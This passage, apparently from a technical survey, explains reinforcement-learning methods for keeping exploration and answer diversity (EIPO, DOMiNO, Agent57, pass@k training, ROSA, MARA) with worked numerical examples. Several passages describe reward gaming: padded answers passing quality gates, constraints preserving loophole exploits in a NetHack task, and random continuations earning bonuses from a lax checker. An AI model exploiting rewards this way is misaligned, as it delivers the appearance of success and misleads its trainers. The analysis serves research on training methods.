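| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
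| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

All six deducted bonuses have the same theoretical guarantee, but the agent couldn't reach the goal with one of them and settled on a slow route with another. When the bonus was slightly smaller, the version that deducted it after one step without subtracting the average also failed. Deducting the bonus after 10 steps was the most reliable, but Forbes and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the delay.

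In another test, the agent had to walk past a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Without a bonus, it learned the best route in about 500 episodes. With random network distillation, it took about 4,000 episodes and settled on a less efficient route. The versions that subtracted the average learned almost as fast as the agent without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues call the agent's distraction a textbook case of the noisy-TV problem, but this environment had no randomness. They also made the predictor learn very slowly, because otherwise the bonus might have faded to almost nothing and left the best policy unchanged anyway.

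This method does not help when the bonus is given only once an answer is finished, as most diversity bonuses for language models are, because the program would deduct the bonus in the same step.

### Putting the task first

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let an agent pursue a bonus only if it costs no task reward. Their method, EIPO, trains two policies. The task-only policy ignores the bonus, and the mixed policy maximizes both rewards, subject to the condition that

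task reward of the mixed policy = task reward of the best task-only policy

Nobody knows the right-hand side in advance, so the program uses the current task-only policy as an estimate. It enforces the condition through a multiplier α, which changes the mixed policy's reward to

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

After a period of training, the program updates the multiplier:

new α = old α − β × (task reward of mixed policy − task reward of task-only policy)

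where β sets the size of the change. If the mixed policy falls behind, α rises and the task counts for more. If it is ahead, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

Suppose the mixed policy watches the screen while the task-only policy reaches the exit for 10 points. With β = 0.1, each update raises α by 1. Under the mixed policy's objective, the exit is worth 10(1 + α) + 10 and the screen is worth 100, so the exit is better once α passes 8. If episodes last 2,000 steps, α has to pass 98. In either case, α keeps rising until the exit is the better choice, so the trainer doesn't have to work out the right weight.

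But if the task-only policy has never found the exit either, both policies earn no task reward. The multiplier then doesn't change, and the mixed policy can watch the screen indefinitely without breaking the rule.

EIPO reduces this risk by having the two policies take turns collecting data and learn from each other's experience. If the mixed policy finds an exit, the discovery can therefore raise the standard for both. This sharing relies on an approximation that is accurate only while the policies behave similarly.

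Chen, Hong and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor of randomly placed dots at the bottom. The dots distracted an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus. With EIPO, α fell during the first half-million steps, stayed level as the agent found the goal, and then rose.

They then compared methods on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus. The table gives the estimated chance that each method outscores an agent trained on the task reward alone, where 0.5 means no difference.

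| Method | Chance of outscoring the task-only agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 0.49 | 0.46–0.52 |
| EIPO | 0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |

The ordinary bonus helped in some games and hurt in others, and no single weight fixed this. A steadily shrinking bonus did better than a constant one, but EIPO had a 0.59 chance of outscoring it. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which suggests that the agent in those games still needed to explore when a fixed schedule would have removed the bonus.

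EIPO did about as well as the best version of the ordinary bonus in the games where that bonus had helped. Its advantage was less consistent when it used Pathak's prediction-error bonus, perhaps because the settings were no longer suitable.

A constraint can also preserve variety in finished policies if it allows a small loss of task reward. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues train a set of policies to differ in the situations they typically visit, while requiring each policy to earn at least a chosen share of the best possible task reward.

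One method might solve a problem 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If a policy must reach at least 85% of the best success rate, the minimum is 76.5%, so the set can include both methods. If it must reach 90% of the best rate, the minimum rises to 81% and the second method is excluded. The trainer therefore decides how much performance to give up for variety, but still has to define which differences count.

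Constraints on task reward have the same weakness as the quality gates used for language models, because a padded correct answer can still pass. If the task reward has a loophole, as in the *NetHack* Oracle task, the constraint helps preserve behavior that exploits it.

### Exploring with a separate policy

Trainers can also give the bonus only to policies they do not plan to use. In 2020, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues introduced Never Give Up, an agent in which one neural network represents a family of policies with different bonus weights. One policy has a weight of zero, so it is trained only on the task reward. The policies share their experience, so if an exploring policy reaches the exit of a maze, the zero-weight policy can learn the route.

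Later that year, Badia, Piot and colleagues followed it with Agent57. It learns the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, and a controller learns which policies are most useful at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set.

Under this arrangement, the zero-weight policy gains nothing from watching the screen. But the exploring policies can still get stuck there, leaving the zero-weight policy with little useful experience to learn from. It also has to learn from actions it would not have chosen, which many training methods handle badly.

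Keeping the two policies similar makes sharing easier but can restrict exploration. Chen, Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalizes the exploring policy for moving away from the task-only one. In the games where a bonus had helped, its average score relative to the task-only agent was 1.54, compared with 385 for an ordinary bonus. The second average is very uncertain, but even the low end of its interval, 86 to 757, is far above 1.54. The exploring policy may have stayed too close to a task-only policy that had found nothing.

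MoDA's role numbers had a similar effect in language models. They mostly limited the damage from a large diversity weight to answers given with a role number.

### Rewarding one success in several attempts

Trainers can also drop the bonus and reward a set of answers for containing at least one that is correct. This is pass@k training. If each answer is correct with probability p, all k answers fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

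pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To see how strongly this rewards a small increase in p, differentiate it. The derivative of (1 − p)^k is −k(1 − p)^(k−1), and the minus sign in front cancels the one from the derivative:

d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 answers fail. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that improving one answer matters only when none of the others is correct. Ordinary training maximizes p itself, so the derivative of its objective with respect to p is always 1.

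| Probability that one answer is correct | Derivative of pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.46 |
| 0.10 | 3.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.0000008 |

Padding, translating or rewording an answer earns no reward because it doesn't make a wrong answer correct. Trying a different method can earn reward if it is unclear which method will work. Suppose half of a set of similar-looking problems can be solved only by algebra and the other half only by geometry. A model that always uses algebra scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@2. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@2 rises to 75%.

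Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, adapted GRPO to the pass@k objective. Their method rewards each possible subset of k answers from a response group if any answer in that subset is correct. An answer's advantage is the average advantage of the subsets that contain it, which a formula computes without listing every subset.

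With eight answers and k = 4, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.00 if it is the only correct one and 0.12 if it is one of four correct answers. If five or more are correct, every subset of four contains a correct answer, so the advantage is zero. Ordinary GRPO would give a correct answer an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only one, 1.00 when four are correct, and 0.77 when five are correct.

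The table shows results on a collection of logic and arithmetic puzzles, with each cell giving pass@1 and then pass@k.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The smaller model gained much more than the larger one. Much of its final improvement came from code-breaking puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% when ordinary training followed pass@k training. The larger model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training may therefore be most useful when a model is stuck on a type of problem it could learn to solve.

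During pass@k training, the model's wrong answers became more varied and its entropy stayed higher. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary training did not work as well, and the largest bonus weight tried made training collapse. To test whether tolerance for mistakes explained the gains, the researchers randomly rewarded some wrong answers, which made the model worse.

Chen, Qin and colleagues conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1, but the larger Qwen model's pass@1 was slightly lower than with ordinary training. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that an update can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1. Pass@k gives more weight to hard problems, so the update can improve performance on them while reducing it on easier ones.

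The incentive to explore also disappears once a problem becomes easy. A model that solves a problem the same way every time has p = 1 and cannot improve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that if a model solves a problem even one time in eight, its pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the policy. In one ordinary training run, continuing from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have preserved more variety without changing the training objective.

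### Treating the reward as uncertain

Pass@k training gives a model no extra reward for giving two different correct answers to the same question. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) address this in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* by using several reward functions, which might represent different users. Their method, ROSA, samples a set of answers and scores the set by its best answer under each reward function. It then averages these scores, weighting each function by how likely it is to be the right one.

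Suppose 60% of users want answer A, 40% want answer B, and each user sees two answers. Two copies of A satisfy 60% of users, while one of each satisfies everyone. Rewording one copy of A does not help because users who want B still don't get it.

The policy draws its two answers independently, so it cannot guarantee one of each. If it gives A with probability q, the share of satisfied users is

0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4 × (1 − q²)

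The first term is the share of users who want A and see it at least once, and the second is the corresponding share for B. The derivative is 1.2(1 − q) − 0.8q, which is zero at q = 0.6. The best policy therefore gives A 60% of the time and satisfies 76% of users, compared with 60% for a policy that always gives A.

The mixture satisfies 52% of users who see only one answer, instead of 60%. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues say their method gives diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That holds when the alternatives are equally popular, but not in this example.

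The best mixture also depends on the number of answers per user. Raising that number from two to eight lowers the best share for A from 60% to about 51%. When each user gets few answers, the best policy can leave out rare preferences altogether. If three answers are preferred by 50%, 45% and 5% of users, the best policy for two answers never gives the third, while the best policy for eight gives it about 18% of the time.

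If the trainer estimates the uncertainty wrongly, the policy learns the wrong mixture. If 90% of users actually want A, the policy trained for a 60–40 split satisfies 82% of those who see two answers. Always giving A would satisfy 90%, and the best mixture would satisfy 91%. If nobody wants B, 40% of the answers are useless. The method also gives no reward for satisfying a group of users that the trainer left out.

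GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues tested ROSA on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different range of lengths. The trained model produced answers in all four ranges and was as accurate as with ordinary training. But using a separate reward function for each kind of user works only if each function is hard to game, and a model could satisfy these by padding short solutions, because they reward length directly.

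In another experiment, eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, but only six, three or one of them had the correct answer. The model had no information about which judges were correct. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and better than methods that penalized disagreement between judges. When judges disagree, a policy that covers several of their answers is more likely to include the right one.

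### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Most language-model training already includes a term that might be expected to preserve variety. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

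GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this formula favors a narrow policy. For two answers A and B, it gives

probability of A / probability of B = (starting probability of A / starting probability of B) × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

Small differences in reward can have large effects. If A scores 0.01 more than B, their starting probabilities are equal and β is 0.001, the best policy gives A about 22,000 times as often as B. If the two answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays at its starting value. A model that initially preferred one correct solution to another by 99 to 1 should therefore keep doing so, whatever the value of β.

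By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer possible at the start keeps a probability above zero. That is compatible with the formula, but a probability 22,000 times smaller than another is zero for most practical purposes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward and says the penalty only counteracts that effect. This explanation fits the first example better. In that example, the best policy without a penalty would always give A, so a weak penalty fails to prevent the collapse but does not cause it. In the second example, the penalty does preserve an existing imbalance.

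Training may also fail to reach the policy that the formula describes. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ideal result of training on right-or-wrong rewards is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. If the network can't represent that distribution, training with a weak penalty may push it towards a few reliably correct answers.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to how training compares the policy with its target, the distribution of answers that training aims for. Ordinary training uses reverse KL, which lets a policy settle on a few of the target's likely answers. Forward KL would penalize the policy for dropping any of them, but it is impractical to calculate, so the paper approximates it within each response group. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues find that a weak KL penalty often makes the target itself narrow, whether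 it uses forward or reverse KL. Covering all of a narrow target would not restore much variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues propose a repair called MARA, which changes the rewards of answers that pass a quality threshold. The program picks a good answer that the starting model considers likely, called the anchor, and raises the rewards of less likely good answers to make up for the difference:

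new reward = anchor's reward + β × log(anchor's starting probability / answer's starting probability)

In the 99-to-1 example with β = 0.001, the less likely solution gets an extra 0.0046 in reward, which is enough to make the best policy give both solutions equally often. In experiments on language models and models that design molecules, MARA increased diversity without lowering quality.

MARA depends heavily on its quality threshold. Among answers that pass, the starting probabilities cancel out of the objective, leaving a constant plus β times the policy's entropy, so MARA is equivalent to an entropy bonus for good answers. If a checker ignores everything after a correct solution, each random continuation counts as another good answer. With β = 0.001, adding 100 words picked at random from a list of 1,000 would earn a bonus of about 0.69, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.
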